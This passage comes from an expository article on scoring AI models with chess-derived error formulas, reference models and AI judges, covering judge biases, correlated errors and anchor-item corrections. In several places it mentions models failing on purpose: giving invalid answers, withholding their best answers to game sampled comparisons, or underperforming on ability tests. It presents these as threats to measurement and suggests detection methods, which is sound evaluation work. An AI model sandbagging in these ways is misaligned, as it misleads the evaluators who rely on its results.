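| | Illegal moves (%) | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Gemini lost an average of 729 centipawns in the randomly placed positions, and 516 of those came from the penalty for illegal moves. An s and c fitted to these data would mostly describe the penalty. It is better to fit them to the valid answers and report the share of invalid ones separately. The same applies to refusals and blank answers in an exam. The separate figure is essential because a model could fail on purpose by giving invalid answers.

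Sometimes a model gives too few valid answers to score. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) had a small model play a board game in which a computer can work out the best moves exactly. After training, the model made an optimal move 77% of the time in the games it completed. There is no comparable figure from before training, because the model forfeited 121 of its 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves.

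The table also shows why an evaluator should leave out memorised questions. A question that appeared in a model's training data is like a book opening, which Regan and Haworth leave out of their fits. Both models did far better in familiar positions. Part of the difference is due to difficulty, since even the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, given two seconds per position, had an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position. The illegal moves are stronger evidence that the models relied on memory, because the rules are the same in every position.

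*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in games between language models. The models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, and their play differed mainly after the opening. *Game Arena* therefore added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular opening positions, and the overall ranking stayed similar. For an exam, the evaluator can write new questions of the same kind. If the subject does clearly worse on them than on equally hard published ones, the evaluator should leave the published questions out of the fit.

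### Questions with an answer key

When a multiple-choice question has an answer key, the key gives the best answer and the reference model only has to score how bad each wrong option is. This makes it possible to fit s and c separately.

Suppose the wrong options B, C and D have losses of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. Two subjects each answer 100 such questions and get 70 right. One chooses B 24 times, C five times and D once, while the other chooses each wrong option ten times. Their scores are the same, but their average errors are 0.135 and 0.300. The first subject's mistakes are mostly near misses. The second seems to guess at random when it doesn't give the right answer.

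Partial credit set by an examiner would serve the same purpose, but using a reference model would save the examiner from grading thousands of wrong options by hand. If the reference model scores a wrong option above the keyed answer, the keyed answer should still rank first, and someone should check the question.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites evidence that the order of the options can change a language model's choices. Shuffling the options for each run prevents a preference for option A from raising or lowering the rating.

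### Free answers

When the subject writes its own answer, there is no list of options, so the evaluator must build one by sampling. If all the samples come from the subject, a model that withholds its best answers will score well, because its loss is measured from the best answer it gave. The list should therefore also include answers from the reference model and several other models.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) defines perfectly rational reasoning as reasoning that maximises expected utility, and also uses sampled answers, estimating a model's shortfall from the utility of K candidates. The choice of K affects the result. If 2% of samples are excellent, a set of ten contains an excellent answer 18% of the time, and a set of 100 contains one 87% of the time. The same mediocre answer would therefore usually have a small loss in the small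 set and a large loss in the large set. Every subject should be scored against the same candidates, or at least the same number from the same sources.

Sampling also produces duplicates. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. Softmax treats all eleven as separate options with equal probability, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the other response gets 9%.

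The double-log formula gives the same result when all the answers are equally good, but it can be much more sensitive to duplicates when they aren't. Suppose the 2700 agent from the chess examples has two options, one with a loss of 0.10, and chooses the worse one 31% of the time. If the list contains five paraphrases of the better answer, the formula lowers the worse answer's share to 0.7%. Softmax, starting from the same 31%, would lower it to 8%. A subject that still chose the worse answer 31% of the time would look far weaker than the 2700 agent, although the two behave identically. Five paraphrases of the worse answer would raise its projected share to 52%, and the same subject would look too strong.

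The simplest remedy is to merge answers that mean the same thing before fitting. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a single final answer, but harder for essays or computer programs, which can partly overlap. For such cases, Pitis recommends the nested logit model, which groups similar answers and gives the probability of choosing a group first and then an answer within it. In Pitis's example, the odds in favour of the ten paraphrases become 10^r to 1, where r is between 0 and 1. Setting r = 1 gives ordinary softmax, r = 0.5 gives odds of about 3 to 1, and the odds approach even as r approaches 0.

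### Reasoning one step at a time

The hardest case is a long solution where each step is a decision. Most steps have no answer key, but the evaluator can estimate a step's value by having a model complete the solution from that point many times and counting how often the final answer is right. If 60 of 100 continuations succeed after one step and 45 of 100 succeed after another, the second step has a loss of 15 percentage points relative to the first. A chess engine evaluates a move in a similar way, by examining the positions that can follow it.

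This works only if something can check the final answer, such as an answer key, program tests or a proof checker. It also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per candidate, a solution with ten steps and five candidates per step needs 5,000 continuations, and each estimated success rate near 50% still has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

The evaluator must also decide which model writes the continuations. If the subject writes them and fails on purpose, good steps will look bad. If a much stronger reference model writes them, a clever shortcut may get a high value even though the subject could never finish the solution from there. The subject would then lose points for sensibly choosing a longer but safer route. Chess has the same problem because engine values assume strong play afterwards.

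Once a solution has gone wrong beyond repair, every further step has a success rate of zero, so all the losses are zero and the subject would appear to make no mistakes from then on. The evaluator should leave out these steps, as Regan and Haworth leave out very one-sided positions.

### Choosing a score

The success rate of continuations is one of four scores a reference model can supply.

| Score | What it measures | Main difficulty |
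|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | How likely the reference model is to write the answer | Depends on length and wording |
| Judge's grade | The reference model's stated opinion of the answer | Few distinct grades, so many ties |
| Reward-model score | How likely people are to prefer the answer | Its scale depends on how consistent those people were |
| Continuation success | How often solutions succeed after this step | Needs many runs and a checkable result |

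A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to an answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of five tokens has a log-probability of −1.1 and one of 20 tokens has −4.5. The longer answer would have a loss of 3.3 even if the two meant the same thing. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid this by comparing only the log-probabilities of the option letters.

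When a judge's grades are used as the values, the result depends on what the judge is asked. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade chess explanations from 1 to 5. Four of the five models got between 4.94 and 4.99 for fluency, including C1-4B, which chose a mistaken move in most of the ordinary positions. Fluency grades would therefore be almost useless as values. Even with a better question, a judge using a five-point scale often gives several candidates the same grade, and the formula treats them as equally attractive.

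Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that the usual method assumes people are more likely to choose the answer with the higher reward, with a fixed rationality parameter β setting how strongly they favour it. With β = 1, an answer whose reward is one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. But Pitis points out that only the product of β and the scale of the rewards can be inferred from choices. If people were less consistent, the reward model would learn smaller differences between the same answers. Halving these differences would also halve a subject's fitted s, making the subject look twice as sensitive with no change in its behaviour.

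Continuation success has the clearest meaning and is closest to an engine's value. When a task can't be checked, a judge or reward model is probably a better choice than log-probability, which measures how likely the reference model is to write an output rather than how good the output is.

### When softmax is exact

One advantage of log-probabilities is that they show how s and c relate to a language model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the internal scores from which a model picks each token as utilities, and the temperature as the scale of the random part of the choice.

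Let q_i be the probability that the reference model gives to option i, with option 0 the most likely. The loss is then

δ_i = ln q_0 − ln q_i

Suppose the subject's log-probabilities are the reference model's divided by a constant T, apart from the adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

ln p_i − ln p_0 = (ln q_i − ln q_0)/T = −δ_i/T

and so

p_i = p_0 × exp(−δ_i/T)

This is softmax with c = 1 and s = T. If the reference model gives a question's three options probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the subject's probabilities are as follows.

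| T, equal to s | Best option (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.7 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 27.9 | 19.8 |

The three rows could also come from a single model, a copy of the reference model run at three temperatures. Its knowledge is the same each time, but its match rate ranges from 52% to 91%, and someone who saw only the fitted s would think the rows showed three levels of skill. The evaluator therefore has to fix the temperature and report it. Abels and colleagues used 0.6, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used each provider's default. The derivation is exact when the answer is a single token. When a model reasons at length before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and its effect on the final answer is hard to predict.

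The double-log formula would misdescribe such a subject. For the row with T = 2, it reproduces the probabilities only with s = 2.2 and c = 0.69. On another question, where the reference model gives the options 40%, 35% and 25%, it needs s = 2.5 and c = 0.94. The subject follows the same rule on both questions, so the change in c comes entirely from using the wrong formula. Softmax may be enough for AI models, even though it failed badly on human chess moves.

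Pitis suggests testing this directly by choosing two options and checking whether the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, as softmax requires, when the evaluator adds or removes other options. An evaluator can easily give an AI model the same question with four options and then with five, whereas nobody can add a legal move to a tournament game.

The derivation also requires the subject to rank all the options exactly as the reference model does, so that the two differ only in how sharply they distinguish between the options. This is a strong condition, and a subject that has information the reference model lacks will violate it.

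Abels and colleagues use a different pair of parameters for one-off choices. Their β is the precision of a softmax rule and corresponds to 1/s. Their lapse rate ε is the share of decisions in which the model chooses at random:

p_i = (1 − ε) × softmax probability + ε/n, for n options

With four options and a lapse rate of 4%, even an absurd answer has a probability of at least 1%. Both the lapse rate and c affect the probability of large errors, but the lapse rate allows for them regardless of their size. It would suit a model that occasionally misreads a question, whereas c would suit one that makes bad errors less often than moderate ones.

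Their task was harder in one way because they also had to estimate what the models valued. They studied three open models in games about sharing money and resources, with various instructions about what to value. Preferences estimated from separate questionnaires didn't consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but a fit to one game did help predict choices in another. An s and c fitted to one kind of question would need the same check before anyone used them to predict answers to another kind.

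### Asking the same question many times

A chess player normally faces a position once, but an evaluator can ask an AI model the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model gets half of all its answers right. It might have an even chance on every question, or it might always get the same half right. An evaluator can distinguish these cases with ten answers per question, but not with one. The fallible agent chooses at random each time, so a model that always repeats its answers doesn't behave like a fallible agent, even if s and c reproduce the model's averages.

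With 100 answers to one question, the evaluator can also compare the formula's probabilities with how often the subject chose each option, to within about ten percentage points. In chess, this is possible only for positions that many players have reached.

But repeated answers add much less information than answers to new questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, ten answers to each of 100 questions are worth only about 122 independent answers when estimating how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. An evaluator who treated them as 1,000 independent answers would make the error bars almost three times too narrow.

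In each game, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 scenarios once. The repeated runs helped them estimate the precision and the lapse rate, and the single runs covered a wider range of situations. Each run started without memory of earlier ones, which is necessary because a model given its previous answer may repeat it.

### The link to goal-directedness

Researchers on AI agents have developed a closely related calculation for a different purpose. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted to measure how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts with a utility for each outcome. For a single decision, it uses softmax with one rationality parameter β, equal to 1/s with c = 1, and finds the β that best predicts the system's choices. The score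 is how much better this prediction is than random guessing:

goal-directedness = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p_β(choice) − ln(1/n)

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

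MacDermott and colleagues prove that the β that predicts best also makes expected utility equal actual utility. For ratings, this means that fitting a one-parameter softmax by maximum likelihood gives the same answer as fitting it to match the average error. The double-log formula lacks this property. With softmax, the evaluator would therefore not have to choose between these two fitting methods, though the predicted match rate could still be wrong.

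Doubling all the utilities also leaves the score unchanged, because β halves to compensate. The score is therefore useful to report beside s, which changes with the reference model's scale. It doesn't replace s, however, because it depends on the number of options and the difficulty of the task. In a small simulated world, an optimal agent's score fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal.

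A system that always chooses the worst option gets the same score as one that always chooses the best, because the utilities fully predict both systems' choices. The first system, however, has a negative β. Regan and Haworth's formula has no equivalent of a negative β, because s is always positive. An evaluator looking for deliberate failure should allow β to be negative and report its sign.

MacDermott and colleagues also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because any system that always acts in the same way looks perfectly directed towards its own actions. Rating has the same problem, so the reference scores have to come from a source other than the subject. If the subject's own log-probabilities served as the reference scores, the derivation above would give s = 1 for every subject, however strong or weak.

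*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore score 1, which is not possible with s or with MacDermott and colleagues' measure. But the evaluator has to measure the abilities separately, and a model that underperforms in those tests too will seem to be using its abilities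 fully.

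## How errors in the reference distort the fit

When nobody knows the best answer, the evaluator has to treat the reference model's top-scored option as the best one. If the reference is wrong, a subject that finds the better answer loses credit. How much this harms the ratings depends partly on how often the reference is wrong, but more on whether the subjects make the same mistakes as the reference.

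### Two options and a fallible reference

Suppose that every question has two options, one of them better. The reference is wrong on a share e of the questions, the subject is right on a share q, and their mistakes are independent. The formula that explained how Crafty could rank champions stronger than itself then becomes

match rate = e + q(1 − 2e)

If the reference is wrong on 20% of questions (e = 0.2), a subject that is right 90% of the time matches it on 74% of questions and a perfect subject matches it on 80%, so the perfect subject still ranks higher.

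A copy of the reference is an exception to this order. It is right on 80% of the questions but matches the reference on 100% because it repeats every mistake. Its match rate is therefore 20 percentage points above the perfect subject's. A third subject, also right on 80% of the questions but with independent mistakes, would match on 68%.

Most real subjects fall somewhere between a copy and an independent judge. If r is the share of questions that the subject and the reference both get wrong, then

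match rate = q − e + 2r

Each extra mistake that the subject shares with the reference replaces two disagreements, one on a question that only the subject got wrong and one on a question that only the reference got wrong. A subject that is ten percentage points less accurate than another will therefore agree with the reference equally often if it shares five more mistakes with the reference per 100 questions.

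A small correlation between a subject's errors and the reference's can reverse a ranking. With e = 0.2, a subject that is right 80% of the time scores the same as an independent subject that is right 90% of the time if its errors have a correlation of 0.19 with the reference's. At a correlation of 0.375, it scores the same as a perfect subject.

With more answer options, two wrong answers are less likely to agree by chance. But the copy still matches the reference on 100% of questions, and the perfect subject matches it on 80%.

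### What happens to s and c

Regan and Haworth's double-log formula always makes the top-scored option the most likely choice. When the reference underrates the best answer, the formula lowers that answer's predicted probability for strong and weak subjects alike. On a two-option question, the formula gives the top-scored option a probability of at least 50%, even when a subject recognises the reference's mistake and will never choose that option.

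No values of s and c can reproduce this behaviour on the questions where it occurs, so the fit spreads the disagreements over all questions with similar losses and treats them as lapses. For example, suppose the reference gives the worse-scored option a loss of 0.1 on half of the questions (close calls) and 1.0 on the other half (clear cases). The subject always answers correctly, and the reference is wrong on 16% of all questions. The table shows two ways of distributing these mistakes.

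| Reference wrong on close calls (%) | Reference wrong on clear cases (%) | Match rate (%) | Average error | Fitted s | Fitted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 84 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.64 |
| 22 | 10 | 84 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

The subject is the same in both rows, so the differences in s and c come entirely from the reference. When the reference errs mainly on close calls, the subject looks insensitive to small differences. When the reference also makes confident mistakes, the fitted c is low and the subject looks inconsistent, as if it blundered on one clear case in ten. A copy of the reference would show no errors, and its fitted s would shrink towards zero.

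Regan's extended formula doesn't solve this, although it sometimes makes an inferior move the most likely one. According to *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5*, the formula uses values from shallower searches to predict the choice but only the deepest values to assess it. It can therefore predict that a player will fall into a trap, but not that a player has seen further than the engine.

Chess mostly avoids the problem because the engine is much stronger than the players, and because the ratings are calibrated on players of known rating who lost points to the same engine mistakes. Calibrating on AI models of known ability would help too, but only for subjects that resemble those models. A model better than all of them will more often be right where the reference is wrong, so the ratings will be least reliable for the most capable subjects.

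Random errors in the scores also make subjects look worse, because the top-scored answer is often one whose score is too high by chance. Suppose ten answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and a subject that picks among the ten at random will appear to lose that much per question. With 100 equally good answers, the apparent loss rises to about 2.5 standard deviations.

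### Why the choices cannot show who was wrong

A match rate of 74% could come from a subject that is right 90% of the time and a reference that is right 80% of the time, from the reverse, or from a perfect reference and a subject that is right 74% of the time. More questions would make the match rate more precise, but they wouldn't distinguish these cases. The sizes of the losses don't help either, because they come from the same reference, and a large loss may mean that either the subject or the reference blundered.

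Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for AI judges that compare answers in pairs. Statisticians often try to remove a judge's preference for long answers by estimating it along with the quality of each answer. In this model, the judge's comparisons depend on

apparent quality = true quality + b × length

where b is the strength of the preference. Adding 0.5 × length to every answer's true quality and subtracting 0.5 from b leaves the apparent quality unchanged, so the comparisons can't reveal b.

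Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every value of b they tried fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Any reported value of b therefore depends on an assumption, usually that length and true quality are unrelated. That assumption can make results worse. On a set of news summaries where people scored longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

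An evaluator needs outside information, such as questions with known answers, to correct the reference model's errors. Collecting more of that model's judgments can't correct them.

### The scale of the scores

Even if the reference ranks every option correctly, s and c depend on how it spaces the scores. Suppose an evaluator replaces every loss with its square, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Replacing s with s² and c with c/2 then gives exactly the same probabilities as before, because

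(δ²/s²)^(c/2) = (δ/s)^c

Squaring the losses would turn the 2700 agent from the chess examples, with s = 0.080 and c = 0.513, into an agent with s = 0.0064 and c = 0.257, without changing any of its choices. Raising the losses to any positive power k turns s into s^k and c into c/k, so the evaluator could get any positive value of c by choosing a suitable k. As with chess engines, values of c are comparable only when they come from the same reference and the same kind of score.

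Changing the scale can also change which subject has the lower average error. Suppose the scores are chances of success. On half of the questions the two options have chances of 99% and 90%, and on the other half 59% and 50%, so choosing the worse option always lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points. On another common scale, log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the loss is 2.40 on the first half and 0.36 on the second.

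Subject A picks the worse option on 10% of the easier questions, where both options are likely to succeed. Subject B picks it on 30% of the harder ones. Neither makes any other mistakes.

| Measure | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate (%) | 95 | 85 |
| Average error in percentage points | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Average error in log-odds | 0.120 | 0.055 |

Subject A's average error is a third of B's on the first scale and more than twice B's on the second. Both scales rank the options correctly on every question, so checking the rankings could not show which scale to use.

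Chess statisticians can use outside data to settle how to scale losses. Course notes from the University at Buffalo describe a newer method with separate constants for players who are ahead and players who are behind. Regan fits these constants to the games of players at each rating level, but AI evaluators don't yet have a comparable group of subjects.

### How often AI judges are wrong

The size of e varies a lot with the task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI judges with expert graders on mathematics solutions written by real students. The two strongest judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, were off by two or more points on 26.3% and 28.7% of the solutions. No judge matched the experts' grade exactly on more than 38% of the solutions.

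A model's own test results can overstate how well it scores other models' answers. *S2J* (2025) looked at problems that two specialised judge models could solve themselves. The smaller one still misjudged other models' answers to 35% of these problems, and the larger one 24%. These judges are small by current standards, but the gap means evaluators should measure a reference by how well it scores answers.

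Judges also do worse on the questions where an evaluator most needs them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge chose between a response revised with a user's feedback and one written without it. The judge preferred the revised response 87.7% of the time when it could have improved the original without the feedback, but 72.2% when it couldn't. If the revised response was always better, e was 0.12 in the first group and 0.28 in the second. By the two-option formula, a ten-percentage-point difference between two subjects would shrink to 7.5 points in the first group and 4.4 in the second.

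The shrinkage can be much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asked judges whether a model's reasoning led to the right answer on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It used an index J to measure how well they told good reasoning from bad. J corresponds to 1 − 2e when both kinds of mistake are equally common, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across judges and subjects. At 0.09, less than a tenth of any real difference remains, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many questions as with a perfect judge.

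All these figures come from tasks where someone could check the judge. On questions that nobody can answer, e is unknown and probably higher.

### Errors that models share

Independent mistakes would only make the ranking less precise, but AI models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

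When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, which makes the graded accuracy the same thing as a match rate. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. A simple equation explains why:

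graded accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the subject is right

For example, suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weak subject also gets 18 of those 20 wrong and, at the Helm rate of 60%, gives the judge's wrong answer on about 11 of them. The judge marks those 11 correct and marks the subject's two right answers wrong, so it overstates the subject's accuracy by about nine percentage points. A strong subject is right on 12 of the 20 and gives the judge's wrong answer on about five, so the judge understates that subject's accuracy by about seven points.

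*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports a case in which a judge reversed the order of two models. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, graded its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, their true accuracies were 41% and 51%, respectively.

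The pattern extended beyond model families. Goel and colleagues measured how much more two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real ability, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

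Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set that labels one response in each pair as better. The judges were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. In a group of six frontier judges, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

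These pairs have two options, so the formula q − e + 2r applies. If one of the three judges were the reference, a perfect subject would match it on 92% of the pairs, while another judge, wrong on 8% of them, would match it on about 93.5%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, the judges were 71% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. With one of them as the reference, a perfect subject would match it on 71% of these pairs, and another judge would match it on about 84%. The reversed ranking can therefore occur with current judges, even when no subject is a copy of the reference.

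Wrong labels may account for some of this overlap. When a label is wrong, all the judges that get the pair right appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their ten judges were weaker and were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges that are wrong on 8% of pairs, a few wrong labels per hundred could account for a large part of the apparent errors.

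It is also hard to tell who is wrong when judges disagree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a decision model, a different kind of judge. The language models made nearly all of the decision model's confident errors too, even when they reasoned at length. Possible causes include shared habits from training, unwritten grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't separate them.

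Flawed human answer keys can distort rankings too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined mislabelled images in the ImageNet test set. Correcting the labels drastically changed how image classifiers ranked on these images, and smaller models tended to overtake larger ones. The larger models had probably learned the labellers' habits along with the real categories.

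Errors that a model shares with its reference can make its results look more precise as well as more favourable. *False Confidence* (2026) scored the same set of one model's outlines of neck vertebrae, on 76 medical images, first against experts' outlines and then against a second model's. The two models had learned partly from the same expert outlines. With the second model as the reference, the spread of scores within patient groups fell to a quarter of its previous size, and a difference between groups became statistically significant. An evaluator therefore can't rely on wide error bars as a warning that the reference is unsuitable.

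### Preferences for familiar, first and longer answers

Judges may also favour their own answers, but this is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate bias from quality by comparing equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Yang and colleagues measured each model's bias as how much more often it chose its own answer than comparisons without its answers would predict. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased.

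This study's measure of quality is fallible. The two scoring models' scores correlated at only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed 80% of the time with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal. If both scoring models overrate a certain style, some pairs classified as equal actually differ in quality.

*UDA* (2025) found that self-preference bias ranged from −38% to +90% on a set of difficult prompts called Arena Hard, so some judges scored their own answers lower than other judges did. An evaluator therefore can't correct every reference's scores by the same amount.

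Part of the cause may be familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that judges favour any text to which they assign high probability, including text by other models. This matters most when the reference's scores are log-probabilities, because a subject that writes like the reference will then have small losses whether or not its answers are good.

The order of the answers affects many judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found that on average they favoured the answer shown first in every language and on every criterion. In English, they gave the same verdict in both orders on only 60% of comparisons. The effect can be worse for long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected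 from coin tosses.

Judges can also favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called two answers a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues tested pairs of answers with the same content, adding phrases to one that sounded authoritative but said nothing new. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer every time, though it penalised obvious padding.

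Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges and found that position bias was strong in several cheap models and small in the frontier ones. The frontier judges found all the best answers without any correction, but they were each tested on only one to three sets of answers. The bias didn't disappear with ability, though. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, from a single set, implies that it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time.

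Presenting each pair in both orders can cancel a judge's preference for a position, but not a preference for length, because the order doesn't change which answer is longer. When Xu and colleagues took the majority verdict over both orders from the biased judges, the share of the best answers that the judges found stayed at 61%. If judges like these were the reference, a subject that answers briefly would get a worse rating than an equally good subject that elaborates.

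## Checking and correcting a fallible reference

An evaluator who knows the reference's error rate e can undo part of the damage by solving the two-option formula for the subject's accuracy:

accuracy = (match rate − e)/(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, a match rate of 0.74 gives 0.54/0.6, or 0.90. Finding e is difficult because the subject's choices don't reveal it.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are questions whose best answer is known independently of the reference. If the reference gets 40 of 200 anchors wrong, its estimated error rate, e, is 0.2.

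The correction is only right if the subject's errors are independent of the reference's. A subject that is right only 80% of the time can also have a match rate of 0.74 if it shares enough of the reference's mistakes, and the formula would put its accuracy at 0.90.

The anchors also have to resemble the other questions. Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of the anchors but on 30% of the open questions. A perfect subject then matches it on 70% of the open questions, and the formula returns 0.83 instead of 1. Errors in this direction are likely, because people can only make anchors from questions they can answer, and open questions are usually harder.

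Having the subject answer the anchors as well removes the need for independence. The evaluator can then measure the reference's sensitivity, which is how often it agrees with the subject when the subject is right, and its specificity, which is how often it disagrees when the subject is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests:

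accuracy = (match rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the subject that is right 80% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.84 and the specificity is 0.65, so the formula gives 0.39/0.49, or 0.80, which is correct.

Prediction-powered inference, a simpler alternative, measures how far the match rate understates the subject's accuracy on the anchors and adds that amount to the match rate on the open questions. If the subject is right on 88% of the anchors but matches the reference on only 72%, a match rate of 74% on the open questions is corrected to an accuracy of 90%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the subject's accuracy differs between the anchors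 and the open questions. Rogan and Gladen's formula still works in that case, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Both methods need enough anchors of each kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI recommendations were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of recommendations that weren't in it, and the Rogan–Gladen correction pushed three of the four estimated rates below zero. The labelling form also showed the AI judge's verdict, which can bias people towards agreeing with it and make the judge's error rate look too low.

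The labels must not come from another model either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Agreement with the full set of labels is therefore mostly agreement with that model.

Anchors can also show whether to correct for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. Xu and colleagues apply such a correction only if it improves agreement with the anchor labels. With ten or more anchors, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trial decisions, though their sample can't rule out a rate of up to 6%. Their other remedy needs no labels. They show the judge a short and a long version of the same content and attribute any systematic difference in its verdicts to length, which is valid only if the rewriting leaves the quality unchanged.

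All these methods correct an accuracy, but they do not correct a fitted s and c. The double-log formula also uses the loss of every wrong option, and correcting the match rate does not change those losses. It is safest to fit s and c only on anchors whose wrong options experts have graded, and to use the open questions only for the corrected accuracy.

### How much labelling a reference can save

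An evaluator with the subject's answers to 200 anchors could ignore the reference and mark those answers directly. For a subject that is right 90% of the time, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The estimate is less precise if the evaluator instead uses the Rogan–Gladen correction with a reference that is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the subject. Its standard error is then 4.7 points, however many open questions the evaluator adds.

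Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right about 85% of the time before the correction can beat marking the anchors alone. Even then, the correction helps most when the subject's accuracy is near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

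A tuned version of prediction-powered inference avoids this loss by giving a poor reference less weight. With unlimited open questions, it makes each anchor worth

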